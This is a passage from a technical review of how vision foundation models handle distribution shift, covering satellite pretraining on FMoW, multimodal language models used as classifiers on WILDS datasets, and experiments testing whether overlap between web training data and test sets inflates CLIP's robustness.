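| | WILDS OOD, worst-region accuracy | 23.8% | – | 46.0% |
| SatMAE ViT-L (pretrained on FMoW) | Original validation set, accuracy | – | 65.9–67.8% | 72.4–77.8% |

SatMAE's reported scores vary between papers. *SatDINO* (2025) lists two fine-tuned accuracies for it, 77.8% from SatMAE's own paper and 72.4% from Scale-MAE's. *Rethinking Transformers Pre-training for Multi-Spectral Satellite Imagery* (2024) repeated the training with SatMAE's public code and got 73.9%. Its own improved model, also pretrained on FMoW, scored 78.1%, which is 0.3 points above the score in SatMAE's paper but about 4 points above the repeated run. *SatMAE* (2022) also reports 81.5%, but for a model that uses three images of each place taken at different times.

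A linear probe on SatMAE scores almost 20 points above the probe on CLIP ViT-B/16. However, SatMAE is a larger network that had already trained on images from this dataset, and its probe trained on the original split, which has several times as many labelled images. After full fine-tuning, SatMAE's range of scores includes the in-distribution score of the largest CLIP model.

FMoW's original split mixes years, so a model pretrained on the whole collection was probably trained on images from the years that WILDS holds out for testing. Even on the official WILDS split, the shift would be smaller for such a model than for CLIP, so its score would need a caveat.

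### Matched comparisons of general and satellite models

A fair comparison changes the pretraining images and as little else as possible. In *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing*, Agrawal, Sathish and Nambiar (2026) compared five satellite models with general models with the same architecture and training method. They froze every model, trained linear probes on 10% of each dataset and tested on the other 90%. The table shows two of their five datasets. RESISC45 has 45 types of scene, and EuroSAT has ten types of land cover at a much coarser resolution.

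| General model → satellite model | Satellite pretraining images | RESISC45, accuracy | EuroSAT, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO → SatDINO, ViT-B/16 | FMoW | 89.0% → 90.7% | 96.2% → 96.4% |
| MAE → Scale-MAE, ViT-L/16 | FMoW | 84.3% → 86.2% | 94.9% → 95.7% |
| MAE → SatMAE, ViT-L/16 | FMoW | 84.3% → 77.8% | 94.9% → 93.7% |
| DINOv3 → satellite DINOv3, ViT-L/16 | 493 million Maxar images | 92.1% → 79.7% | 95.9% → 94.3% |
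| CLIP → RemoteCLIP, ViT-L/14 | Captioned satellite images | 91.3% → 93.0% | 93.5% → 94.9% |

SatMAE and Scale-MAE were trained on the same FMoW images with the same kind of network, but SatMAE does worse than ordinary MAE and Scale-MAE does better, so training on satellite images does not guarantee better features. SatMAE is also weak on other satellite datasets, which suggests that its high FMoW score depends partly on having trained on FMoW. Agrawal and colleagues did not test on FMoW, perhaps because three of their five satellite models had trained on it.

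RemoteCLIP's gains over CLIP are small but consistent. On the three datasets absent from its pretraining, it beat CLIP by 0.4 to 1.7 points with a linear probe. The gains were larger, at 1.6 to 6.6 points, when Agrawal and colleagues instead labelled each image by its most similar training images, without training a classifier.

The satellite DINOv3 result conflicts somewhat with its developers' findings. *DINOv3* (2025) tested frozen 7-billion-parameter networks on GEO-Bench, a collection of satellite tasks. The satellite version averaged 81.1% on classification and the web version 81.6%. Agrawal and colleagues found gaps of up to 22.5 points, but they used much smaller networks, each trained to imitate the larger version. This training may have worked less well for the satellite version, or their datasets may resemble the Maxar images less closely than GEO-Bench does. Neither comparison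 shows an overall advantage for satellite pretraining, although the satellite model is stronger on some GEO-Bench tasks.

### Where specialised training helps under shift

Specialised pretraining clearly helps on tissue images from new hospitals, but general models can nearly catch up with enough labels and the right adaptation. Koyun's AUROC scores can be roughly converted to accuracy for this comparison. If tumour and healthy scores follow bell curves of equal width and the two classes are equally common, the highest possible accuracy is

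$$\mathrm{acc}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

With all 14,000 training patches from one hospital, CLIP's average AUROC at new hospitals is 0.885 and Virchow2's is 0.996, which convert to accuracies of about 80% and 97%. Chi and colleagues' systems, built on a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14, reach 96% accuracy on the official test set, but they use far more labels and a few unlabelled images from the new hospital.

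The two results are not directly comparable. The 97% assumes an ideal cut-off at each new hospital, which a user would need some labels to find. It is also an average over all hospitals, whereas the official test set comes from the one whose images look most distinctive. All these scores are uncertain because most tumour patches within each hospital come from only two or three slides. Still, pathology pretraining seems to do more to reduce the labels and adaptation needed than to raise the best achievable accuracy.

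A literature search found no score on the official WILDS split of FMoW for RemoteCLIP, SkyCLIP, SatMAE or the satellite DINOv3. The best documented result, 53.1% accuracy in the worst region, comes from a general CLIP model fine-tuned by Li and colleagues. The matched comparisons give little reason to expect a satellite model to do much better when all 76,863 labelled training images are available. RemoteCLIP may be worth trying when labels are scarce, because Agrawal and colleagues found the largest differences between general and satellite models with only 1–5% of the labels.

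## Multimodal language models used as classifiers

CLIP and its specialised versions score an image against a fixed set of sentences. Multimodal language models such as GPT-4V and Gemini take an image as part of a prompt and answer in text, so they produce no score for each class. To use one as a classifier, researchers have to put the classes into a question and turn the written answer into a label, and both steps affect the measured accuracy.

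### From a written answer to a label

*How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced a prompt that later studies adapted. The prompt contains the image, a question about what is in it, and every class name in the dataset. The model has to reply with one choice from the list, a confidence between 0 and 1, and its reasoning.

A model can ignore the list. If the list contains "impala" and the model answers "antelope", a script that looks for an exact match counts the answer as wrong. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, measured how much such details matter on 31,250 ImageNet images from 625 classes. They compared three ways of getting a label:

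- The prompt lists all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and only an exact match counts.
- The prompt lists all the classes, and a text encoder maps any answer outside the list to the class name with the closest embedding.
- The prompt has no list, and the text encoder maps every answer to a class name.

| Model | List, exact match | List, other answers mapped | No list, all answers mapped |
|---|---|---|---|
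| LLaVA-OneVision, 72B | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| InternVL3.5, 38B | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, 235B | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% |

LLaVA-OneVision gains 19 points when it is not given a list of class names, while GPT-4o loses more than four. InternVL3.5 scores 21 points higher than LLaVA-OneVision with exact matching but three points lower without a list, so the choice of evaluation protocol can reverse a ranking.

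Multiple choice is easier because the prompt offers only a few classes, usually four, one of which is right. An ocelot is much easier to tell from a teapot, a bridge and a lorry than from a margay, a bobcat and a house cat. Kisel and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 10–15% when the wrong options were classes that a strong classifier tends to confuse with the right one, rather than random classes.

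Errors in the labels also make these models look worse than they are. Kisel and colleagues relabelled the 31,250 images and allowed several correct labels for each. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while the best classifier trained on ImageNet stayed at 90%. That classifier had learned ImageNet's labelling patterns as well as its objects. Something similar may happen on iWildCam, where some frames are labelled with an animal that has already left. A model that correctly answers "empty" is marked wrong on those frames, while a fine-tuned model can learn to predict the incorrect label. But Kisel and colleagues left most wildlife species out of the relabelling because they are hard to identify, so the size of the effect on camera-trap images is unknown.

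### How precise is 39 out of 177?

Han and colleagues tested GPT-4V in late 2023 on samples of about 180 images per dataset, then about 1,800, because OpenAI limited each account to 100 requests a day and later to 500. Even at 500 a day, one account would have needed 86 days to classify the 42,791 images in iWildCam's OOD test set.

On FMoW, GPT-4V labelled 39 of 177 images correctly, or 22.0%. If $\hat p$ is the measured accuracy, $n$ the number of images and $z=1.96$, the 95% Wilson confidence interval is

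$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With 39 of 177 correct, the interval is 0.226 ± 0.061, so the accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 16.6% to 28.7%. Zero-shot CLIP ViT-L/14 scores 21.1% on FMoW's OOD images, near the middle of that range. The larger sample, with 428 of 1,800 correct, narrows the range to 21.9–25.8%. Small samples can be off by several percentage points, as with Gemini, which scored 33.3% on 168 images but 27.1% on 1,743.

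The formula accounts only for sampling error, not for failed queries, which Han and colleagues dropped from the total. Queries failed for three of the 180 FMoW images, which hardly matters, but GPT-4V returned an answer for only 535 of 1,800 chest X-rays. Han and colleagues attribute some failures to usage limits and network faults, and others to unfamiliar images. If the model tends to return no answer for difficult images, leaving them out raises its score.

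### GPT-4V and Gemini in 2023 and 2024

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested 14 models, including the same versions of GPT-4V and Gemini, with a similar prompt. Both groups report plain accuracy with no training on the task. The CLIP model is ViT-B/16 in Han and colleagues' rows and ViT-L/14@336px in the others.

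| Dataset | Study | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5, 13B | GPT-4V | Gemini Pro Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | Han and colleagues, 1,800 images | 16.1% | 14.7% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| | Zhang, Li and colleagues | 21.1% | 14.8% | 22.0% | 26.8% |
| iWildCam | Han and colleagues, 1,800 images | 6.4% | 1.4% | 26.5% | 34.3% |
| | Zhang, Li and colleagues | 29.6% | 5.4% | 52.3% | 68.2% |
| Terra Incognita | Han and colleagues, 1,800 images | 21.4% | 48.8% | 45.9% | 51.9% |
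| | Zhang, Li and colleagues | 13.3% | 66.8% | 61.9% | 66.8% |
| Camelyon17 | Han and colleagues, 1,800 images | 49.7% | 50.8% | 51.3% | 53.2% |
| | Zhang, Li and colleagues | 50.2% | 50.8% | 46.2% | 50.2% |

Several generations of models have replaced GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision, so the scores in the table don't indicate what the largest current models can do.

The two studies agree closely on FMoW, but on iWildCam one study's scores for GPT-4V and Gemini are twice the other's. Han and colleagues' table lists 206 domains and 323 classes for iWildCam, while Zhang, Li and colleagues describe 206 categories and 323 training locations. Han and colleagues almost certainly swapped the two numbers. Correcting the swap doesn't explain the gap in scores, because both tests then have 206 classes.

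A difference in the mix of species is the most likely explanation. Han and colleagues drew random images from each class, which gives rare species far more weight than they have in the full dataset. A model that recognises 80% of empty frames and 25% of animals would have an accuracy of 44% if 35% of the images were empty, as in the WILDS version, but about 25% if each of the 206 classes had the same number of images. The CLIP scores fit this explanation. ViT-L/14@336px gets 29.6% in Zhang, Li and colleagues' test, close to the 28.7% Chi and colleagues measured for ViT-L/14 on the whole WILDS OOD test set. Han and colleagues' 6.4% for ViT-B/16 is less than half of Chi and colleagues' 14.9%.

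The explanation is a guess, because Zhang, Li and colleagues do not say how many iWildCam images they used or how they sampled them. They may also have shortened the list of species, as they apparently did in another experiment on the same dataset.

Neither set of scores should be compared directly with the macro F1 figures for fine-tuned models. A sample of 180 images can't include all 206 classes, and 1,800 images give about nine per class, too few for a stable F1 score on a rare species. Accuracy allows a rough comparison. Zhang, Li and colleagues present GPT-4V and Gemini as ahead of earlier state-of-the-art methods on iWildCam, but the WILDS baseline reaches 71.6% accuracy on the OOD test set, above Gemini's 68.2%. On FMoW, Gemini's 27.1% is about half the baseline's 53.0% and below the 30.8% that Vogt-Lowell and colleagues got from a linear probe on a small CLIP model with about 2,300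 labelled images.

OpenAI and Google have not published the training data of these models, so outsiders can't tell whether the models had already seen the test images. Han and colleagues suggest that high scores on PACS mean the models had trained on similar pictures, and that scores near chance on medical images mean they had not. But a task can be easy or hard for other reasons, so accuracy alone is poor evidence of what a model trained on.

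### Tissue images and the trap in "failure cases"

On Camelyon17, all the models tested in the two studies score close to the 50% expected from random guessing, except Kosmos-2, a small model that gets 18.9%. GPT-4V does much better on everyday objects, with 96.9% on PACS and 88.9% on OfficeHome in Han and colleagues' test. It gets 8.4% on chest X-rays with 15 classes, and answers about half of the two-class questions on whether a drawn molecule is active correctly.

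Han and colleagues also collected 180 images from each dataset, all of which CLIP had misclassified. On Camelyon17, GPT-4V was right on all 157 of these patches that it answered, and Gemini on all 176. A model that scores 51% on random patches cannot have learned to recognise the difficult ones perfectly, so these scores are not the sign of robustness that Han and colleagues take them to be. CLIP probably gives nearly every patch one label, while GPT-4V and Gemini give nearly every patch the other, so CLIP's errors all come from the class that GPT-4V and Gemini favour. LLaVA got only 5 of the 180 right, as one would expect if it shares CLIP's bias.

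Any test set built from one model's mistakes has a milder version of this problem. If it contains only images that CLIP misclassified, CLIP scores zero by construction, and every other model looks better compared with CLIP than it would on a fair sample.

### Worse than the encoder inside

LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's ViT-L/14@336px as its image encoder and passes the output to a language model. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 and this version of CLIP on the same datasets, so their scores show the effect of classifying with a language model instead of CLIP's text encoder.

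| Dataset | Classes | CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 345 | 76.7% | 48.0% |
| iWildCam | 206 | 29.6% | 5.4% |
| OfficeHome | 65 | 85.4% | 73.6% |
| FMoW | 62 | 21.1% | 14.8% |
| Terra Incognita | 10 | 13.3% | 66.8% |
| PACS | 7 | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| VLCS | 5 | 73.4% | 97.5% |
| Camelyon17 | 2 | 50.2% | 50.8% |

LLaVA scores lower than its own encoder on every dataset with 62 or more classes and matches or beats it on every dataset with ten or fewer. Long lists of class names seem to cause much of the difficulty, at least for a model of this size. Kisel and colleagues' results support this, since LLaVA-OneVision did far better on ImageNet with no list than with 1,000 names in the prompt. However, LLaVA's 53-point lead on Terra Incognita is inflated by a weak baseline of 13.3%, as other papers report 33% to 39% there for the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16.

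Zhang, Li and colleagues considered three possible causes of the failures on medical and molecular images. The model might misinterpret the class names, its encoder might miss relevant details, or the model might get both right but fail to connect the details to the class names. They call the last cause "mapping deficiency".

To test whether the models understood the class names, they added background on the task and a description of each class to the prompt. Across nine datasets, Gemini's average rose by 3.7 points and GPT-4V's fell by 18.5. Gemini's accuracy on Camelyon17 stayed at about 50%. To test the encoder, they trained a linear probe on CLIP's features, which beat both models by a wide margin. On skin lesions, it scored 84%, against 53% for GPT-4V and 41% for Gemini. They reasoned that modern multimodal models have better encoders than CLIP, so the fault had to be in the mapping.

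This argument by elimination is weak for two reasons. The encoders of GPT-4V and Gemini are unpublished, so a probe on CLIP does not measure them. The probe scores are also suspect, because CLIP's probe scores 100% on FMoW in the same table. Goyal and colleagues' probe on the smaller ViT-B/16 reached 48.2% on FMoW's ID images after training on the full set, and a larger network would not close that gap. Zhang, Li and colleagues may have used only a few classes or included test images in the training set.

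Their conclusion is still plausible for camera traps, where a linear probe on CLIP does far better than zero-shot classification with class names. For satellite images it can only be part of the explanation, because CLIP's features seem incomplete for that task.

### Labelled examples in the prompt

If the model has the right features but does not connect them to the labels, a few labelled images might supply that connection. In-context learning puts these images and their labels in the prompt before the image to classify, without changing the model's weights.

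Zhang, Li and colleagues tried this on iWildCam with examples from the same cameras as the test images:

| Labelled images in the prompt | GPT-4V | Gemini Pro Vision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.4% | 92.5% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| 4 | 92.3% | 98.9% |
| 8 | 100% | 98.9% |

The task is much easier than the full iWildCam benchmark. In the test cases that Zhang, Li and colleagues print, the model has only two choices, the scientific names of the impala and Grevy's zebra. That would explain why Gemini starts at 92.5% when it scored 68.2% in their main test. GPT-4V's steep improvement may show little more than that it can learn from two or three pictures which scientific name belongs to the zebra.

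The results with examples from other cameras are more useful for judging robustness. Eight such examples raised GPT-4V's accuracy by 28.8 points, compared with 36.6 for examples from the test cameras. Zhang, Li and colleagues also ran a test in which the examples showed one species only at one camera and the other species only at another. The test images reversed this pairing, so a model that relied on the background would get them wrong. With two examples, Gemini's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 78.6%. With eight, it was back at 93.6%, and GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 80% to 88%. GPT-4V's scores in this test are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little.

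Tissue images are a harder case, and there the choice of examples turns out to matter. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Large Multimodal Models to Distribution Shifts*, tested Gemini on 450 Camelyon17 patches. Each of the five hospitals served in turn as the new one, and the examples came from the other four. They compared three ways of choosing them:

1. Pick labelled patches at random.
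2. Embed the new patch and all the labelled ones with a frozen CLIP encoder, and pick the labelled patches with the highest cosine similarity.
3. Do the same with an encoder fine-tuned on the labelled patches. Its loss rewards correct labels and also pulls together patches of the same class, including those from different hospitals.

| Example in the prompt | Gemini's average accuracy over five hospitals |
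|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| One, random | 53.9% |
| One, nearest by frozen CLIP features | 59.9% |
| One, nearest by fine-tuned features | 62.8% |

With 450 patches, the sampling error on each score is about 4.5 points either way. The three-point difference between the frozen and fine-tuned encoders could therefore be due to chance, though the fine-tuned encoder also did better on skin lesions.

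Seven examples chosen with the fine-tuned encoder raised accuracy by 34.2 points, to about 88%. Most of that gain probably comes from the encoder. Zhou, Han and colleagues also used a fine-tuned CLIP model directly as a classifier, without Gemini, and it gained 32.4 points over the same baseline. When nearly all seven retrieved patches have the right label, Gemini only has to repeat the most common one. The paper does not compare Gemini with a majority vote over the seven labels, which would show whether Gemini adds anything. The method also loses the main advantage of in-context learning, because it requires collecting labelled patches from several hospitals and training a network on them. Chi and colleagues' systems also need such labelled patches, and they reach 96% on the official test set.

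Zhou, Han and colleagues argue that selecting better examples could improve results much further. They paired each of 77 patches with 50 different examples, one at a time, and the model classified 73 patches correctly with at least one example. That result greatly overstates the potential, because with two classes, a model guessing at random would be right at least once in 50 attempts on practically every patch.

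### Small models on camera-trap photographs in 2026

Many camera traps have no reliable internet connection, so a model that identifies species on site has to run on a small computer. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (Zhou, Siripuram et al., 2026) compares BioCLIP with four open models small enough to do this: three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and one of Google's Gemma 3. Each model classified 200 photographs from six camera-trap collections and, for comparison, 200 clear photographs of the same species from iNaturalist. Every prompt listed 96 species, so guessing would be right about 1% of the time.

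| Model | iNaturalist photographs | Camera-trap photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2B | 39.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, 4B | 36.7% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 56.5% | 34.2% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 30.5% | 18.2% |
| BioCLIP, on images cropped to the animal | 89.0% | 71.0% |

BioCLIP's lead is very large, but it drops 18 points between the two kinds of photograph, about as much as the best language model. Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues attribute the loss in all the models to blur, darkness and animals half out of the frame, rather than to anything specific to general-purpose training. The confidence interval for BioCLIP's drop runs from 10 to 26 points, so the data would also fit a clear difference between its drop and the language model's.

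It is unclear which BioCLIP they used. They cite the first version but give its size as 300 million parameters, about twice that of a CLIP-type ViT-B/16. The 71.0% is also far above the 31.7% that Gu and colleagues found for the first BioCLIP on five other camera-trap collections with fewer species each. Both the size and the 71.0% fit BioCLIP 2 better. Both versions were trained on large numbers of citizen-science photographs, so the training data may have included some of the iNaturalist test images.

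Part of the gap between the language models and BioCLIP is unrelated to recognising animals. On the camera-trap photographs, the smallest Qwen3-VL gave no usable answer to 48.7% of the questions, and each of these counted as an error. It was right on roughly 44% of the questions it did answer, though those may have been the easier ones. BioCLIP avoids unusable answers because it always picks a name from the list. The language models also ran with their weights rounded to four bits to save memory, which can lower accuracy, while BioCLIP ran at full precision. The 8B model rarely failed to answer, so its 39-point deficit to BioCLIP on cropped images is the cleanest comparison. The study leaves open whether models much larger than 8B would come closer.

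Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues also asked the models for the scientific name without giving them a list of candidate species. Between 5.9% and 9.6% of the answers looked like species names but matched no species in the Global Biodiversity Information Facility's catalogue. Gemma 3 produced such names three to eight times as often as the Qwen3-VL models. Providing a list avoids most of these errors, and conservation projects usually know which animals live near their cameras, so they can provide one.

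## Experiments on whether pretraining data overlap inflates robustness

A model trained on hundreds of millions of web images may already have trained on some of the images that researchers later use to test it. Its OOD score would then overstate how well it handles new data. The overlap can take three forms:

- The training set contains exact copies of test images.
- It contains near-duplicates, such as cropped or resized versions of test images.
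- It contains many other images in the same style, such as sketches, though none of them copies a test image.

Researchers can find copies and near-duplicates by searching the training set, but to measure how much a model gains from a whole style of image, they have to retrain it without that style.

### Searching for duplicates

Radford and colleagues checked 35 evaluation datasets against CLIP's training images. For each dataset, they ran a duplicate detector, inspected the closest matches by eye and set a similarity threshold. Test images above the threshold went into an "overlap" subset and the rest into a "clean" subset. They then compared the zero-shot accuracy of one large CLIP model on the full dataset and on the clean subset. If $p$ is the share of test images that overlap, the difference is

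$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{all}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}=p\,(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{overlap}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}})$$

so a small overlap cannot inflate a score by much. The average overlap was 3.2% and the median 2.2%, and nine datasets had none. With a 3.2% overlap, a model that was 20 points more accurate on the duplicates would gain only 0.6 points overall.

Overlap changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points on only seven datasets. The largest gain was 0.6 points on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs with 12.1% overlap. This implies that CLIP was about five points more accurate on the duplicates than on the other images.

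The largest overlap, 21.5%, was on Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photo was taken. Radford and colleagues built this dataset from YFCC100M, a photo collection that also supplied some of CLIP's training images. The overlap raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, because a duplicate mainly helps a zero-shot model if its caption contains the answer, and these captions often did not mention the location.

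Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check how many duplicates their detector missed among 400 million images, and that the overlapping images may be easier or harder than the rest. In one video dataset, many of the "duplicates" were black frames between scenes, and accuracy on the flagged images was about 20 points lower than on the rest. On CIFAR-100, many matches were false because small birds and planes look alike in its tiny images. Camelyon17's 96-pixel tissue patches could also produce false matches.

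*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) criticises this analysis for assuming that the overlapping images have the same distribution as the rest of the test set. It instead removes every test image that closely resembles a YFCC100M image and scores CLIP again. Accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on a version of ImageNet with artificially altered textures. This suggests that overlap helps CLIP on natural shifts, but the method has a similar flaw. A typical photograph of a dog is easier to classify than an odd one and more likely to have a close match on the web, so removing images with close matches makes the test harder even if CLIP memorised nothing.

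*Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) found very little overlap between three public web collections and 25,417 test images. A copy detector flagged 1,195 matching pairs, and manual inspection confirmed 15 overlapping test images. Removing them changed the models' average score for matching images to captions by at most 0.02 points.

### Retraining without the most similar images

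Researchers can separate memorisation from difficulty by keeping the test set fixed and changing the training set. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues did this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), using LAION-400M, an open collection of image-text pairs from the web. They measured the similarity of two images by the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings.

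They first counted near-duplicates. LAION-400M had near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's classes, while ImageNet's training set had near-duplicates of 0.04%. For the ordinary ImageNet test set, the figures were 0.14% for LAION-400M and 2.67% for ImageNet's training set. Both differences make LAION models look more robust, because duplicates raise their scores on ImageNet-Sketch and raise ImageNet models' scores on the ordinary test set. But duplicates can explain at most 3.1 points of the gap on ImageNet-Sketch, where a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M scores 49.4% and a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet scores 27.6%.

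Similarity to the training set predicts accuracy. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches whose closest training image had a similarity of about 0.38, and 69% of those with a near-identical training image. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues also deleted 50 to 150 million images from LAION-200M, a version of LAION without internal duplicates, and retrained CLIP. Deleting the images most similar to a test set lowered accuracy on it much more than deleting random images. Deleting the least similar images had almost no effect on accuracy until only 100 million were left.

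These images were not simply of higher quality, since in several cases deleting the ones closest to an ImageNet test set raised accuracy on pictures of digits.

Their main experiment deleted far fewer images. A large web collection will often contain an image closer to a given test image than anything in ImageNet, and they wanted to remove only that advantage. For a test image $t$, let

$$s_{\mathrm{IN}}(t)=\max_{x\,\in\,\mathrm{ImageNet}} s(t,x)$$

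be the similarity of its closest ImageNet training image. They deleted a LAION image $x$ if $s(t,x)>s_{\mathrm{IN}}(t)$ for any test image $t$. For example, suppose that the ImageNet image closest to a sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.62 (an invented number). A LAION sketch with a similarity of 0.70 to it goes, and one with 0.60 stays. They also added ImageNet's training images to LAION, so the closest remaining image was exactly as close as it would be for an ImageNet model.

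They then trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on each reduced collection. The table gives zero-shot accuracy. The second-to-last column is for a model trained without the images too close to that row's test set, and the last column is for a model trained without the images too close to any of the six test sets.

| Test set | Share with near-duplicates in LAION-400M | Images deleted for this test set | Accuracy, nothing deleted | Accuracy, deleted for this test set | Accuracy, deleted for all six |
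|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.14% | 377,340 | 68.7% | 68.6% | 68.1% |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24% | 274,325 | 59.7% | 59.8% | 58.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 3.1% | 8,342,783 | 50.2% | 44.8% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) | 1.0% | 5,735,749 | 72.9% | 69.5% | 67.9% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled a classifier) | 0.07% | 138,852 | 23.3% | 23.0% | 22.2% |
| ObjectNet | 0% | 266,025 | 44.0% | 43.7% | 44.4% |

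Accuracy fell clearly only on the two test sets of drawings and renditions. Changes of about one percentage point mean little, since ObjectNet accuracy ranged from 43.7% to 45.3% across models whose training sets differed by deletions mostly aimed at other test sets.

Even on sketches, CLIP keeps most of its advantage. An ImageNet model with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy would get about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so CLIP's effective robustness there fell from about 36 points to about 31. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues concluded that training images highly similar to the test images contribute to CLIP's robustness but are not its main cause.

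The result depends on CLIP embeddings being a good measure of similarity. A larger CLIP model gave similar results in a comparison of ImageNet's training images with the test sets, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93, but it could make the same errors as the smaller model. The deletions also left most other drawings in place. If the test image is a sketch of a dog, the procedure removes the closest dog sketches but keeps sketches of cats and horses, from which CLIP could still learn how sketches look.

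### Retraining on photographs alone

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tests whether CLIP needs to train on the style of the test images. One author labelled 19,000 LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images, such as photographs, keep fine texture, while renditions, such as sketches and paintings, have flat or simplified texture. The researchers then trained classifiers on these labels and counted an image as natural or as a rendition only if the classifiers' confidence passed a strict threshold.

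At least 7.9% of LAION-200M consisted of renditions. In the collection from the 2023 study, the share was still at least 6.4% after the deletions for all six test sets. That study had therefore removed the closest matches but only a small share of the renditions.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP ViT-B/32 models on LAION-Natural, which has about 57 million natural images, and on mixtures of the same size. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets. The scores below are average zero-shot accuracies over five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions.

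| Training set (57 million images) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural images, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions falls by more than half, while accuracy on photographs stays about the same. On most rendition test sets, the model trained on natural images scored about 40% as high as one trained on a random sample, and this ratio changed little between 4 million and 57 million training images. More photographs alone therefore seem unlikely to close the gap.

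Only about 8% to 14% of the random sample is renditions, yet training on it gives nearly the same accuracy on renditions as training on a mixture with 23%. A modest share of a style may be enough, although the random sample also contains many ambiguous images, such as photographs with drawn elements.

The two studies are compatible. CLIP can classify a sketch without having trained on near-copies of it, but it does much worse if it has hardly trained on sketches at all. Some ability still transfers, since 17.8% accuracy is far above chance with hundreds of classes.

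The classifier for natural images was about 95% accurate on held-out LAION images, so LAION-Natural probably still contains a few renditions, and removing them all may hurt performance more than measured. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control for which objects appeared in each set. The natural images might lack some subjects that LAION mostly shows as drawings, which would exaggerate the effect of style.

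Removing renditions did not reduce effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which consist of photographs. A new camera site or an unusual viewpoint is more like these shifts than like a change from photographs to sketches. But the experiment cannot explain why CLIP is robust to them, because LAION-Natural still contains photographs of many kinds of scene from many angles. Testing whether those photographs account for the robustness would require removing, say, all photographs of objects in odd positions, a category much harder to define than "sketch".

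### Captions, training method and data

CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in more than its training images. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss.

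To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They then trained the same kind of network on these images both as CLIP, using the captions, and as an ordinary classifier, using the class labels. The CLIP models fell on roughly the same lines as ordinary ImageNet models, so captions gave them no extra robustness. However, the best of these CLIP models reached only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 63% and 42% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

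A second experiment avoided this problem by using 15 million images from YFCC. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on the images alone. Without using a language model, they then fine-tuned it on labels made by searching the captions for ImageNet class names. The resulting model matched the performance of CLIP trained on the same collection. Earlier work had already ruled out the number of images as the source of robustness, since training on random subsets only moves a model along the line.

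Fang and colleagues concluded that more diverse training images are the main cause of the robustness. Captions help indirectly by letting developers train on varied web images that nobody has sorted into classes. The experiments do not identify which kinds of variety matter, though later work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues partly answers this for sketches and paintings.

Training on more web data does not always make a model more robust. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compared six web datasets and found that CLIP's robustness varied with the dataset it was trained on. Training on a mixture of sources gave robustness between that of the individual sources. Adding a large general collection to a smaller one that suits the task could therefore lower effective robustness, even if accuracy rises.

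A well-chosen collection can also match one twice its size. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) kept the 100 million LAION images closest to the six ImageNet test sets. A model trained on them averaged 50.7% accuracy over those sets, the same as one trained on all 200 million images. A model trained on 100 million images chosen without reference to the test sets averaged 43.7%. The comparison favors the first collection, because it was chosen using the test images, but it suggests that web images similar to camera-trap or satellite pictures could be worth seeking out.

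### What carries over to WILDS

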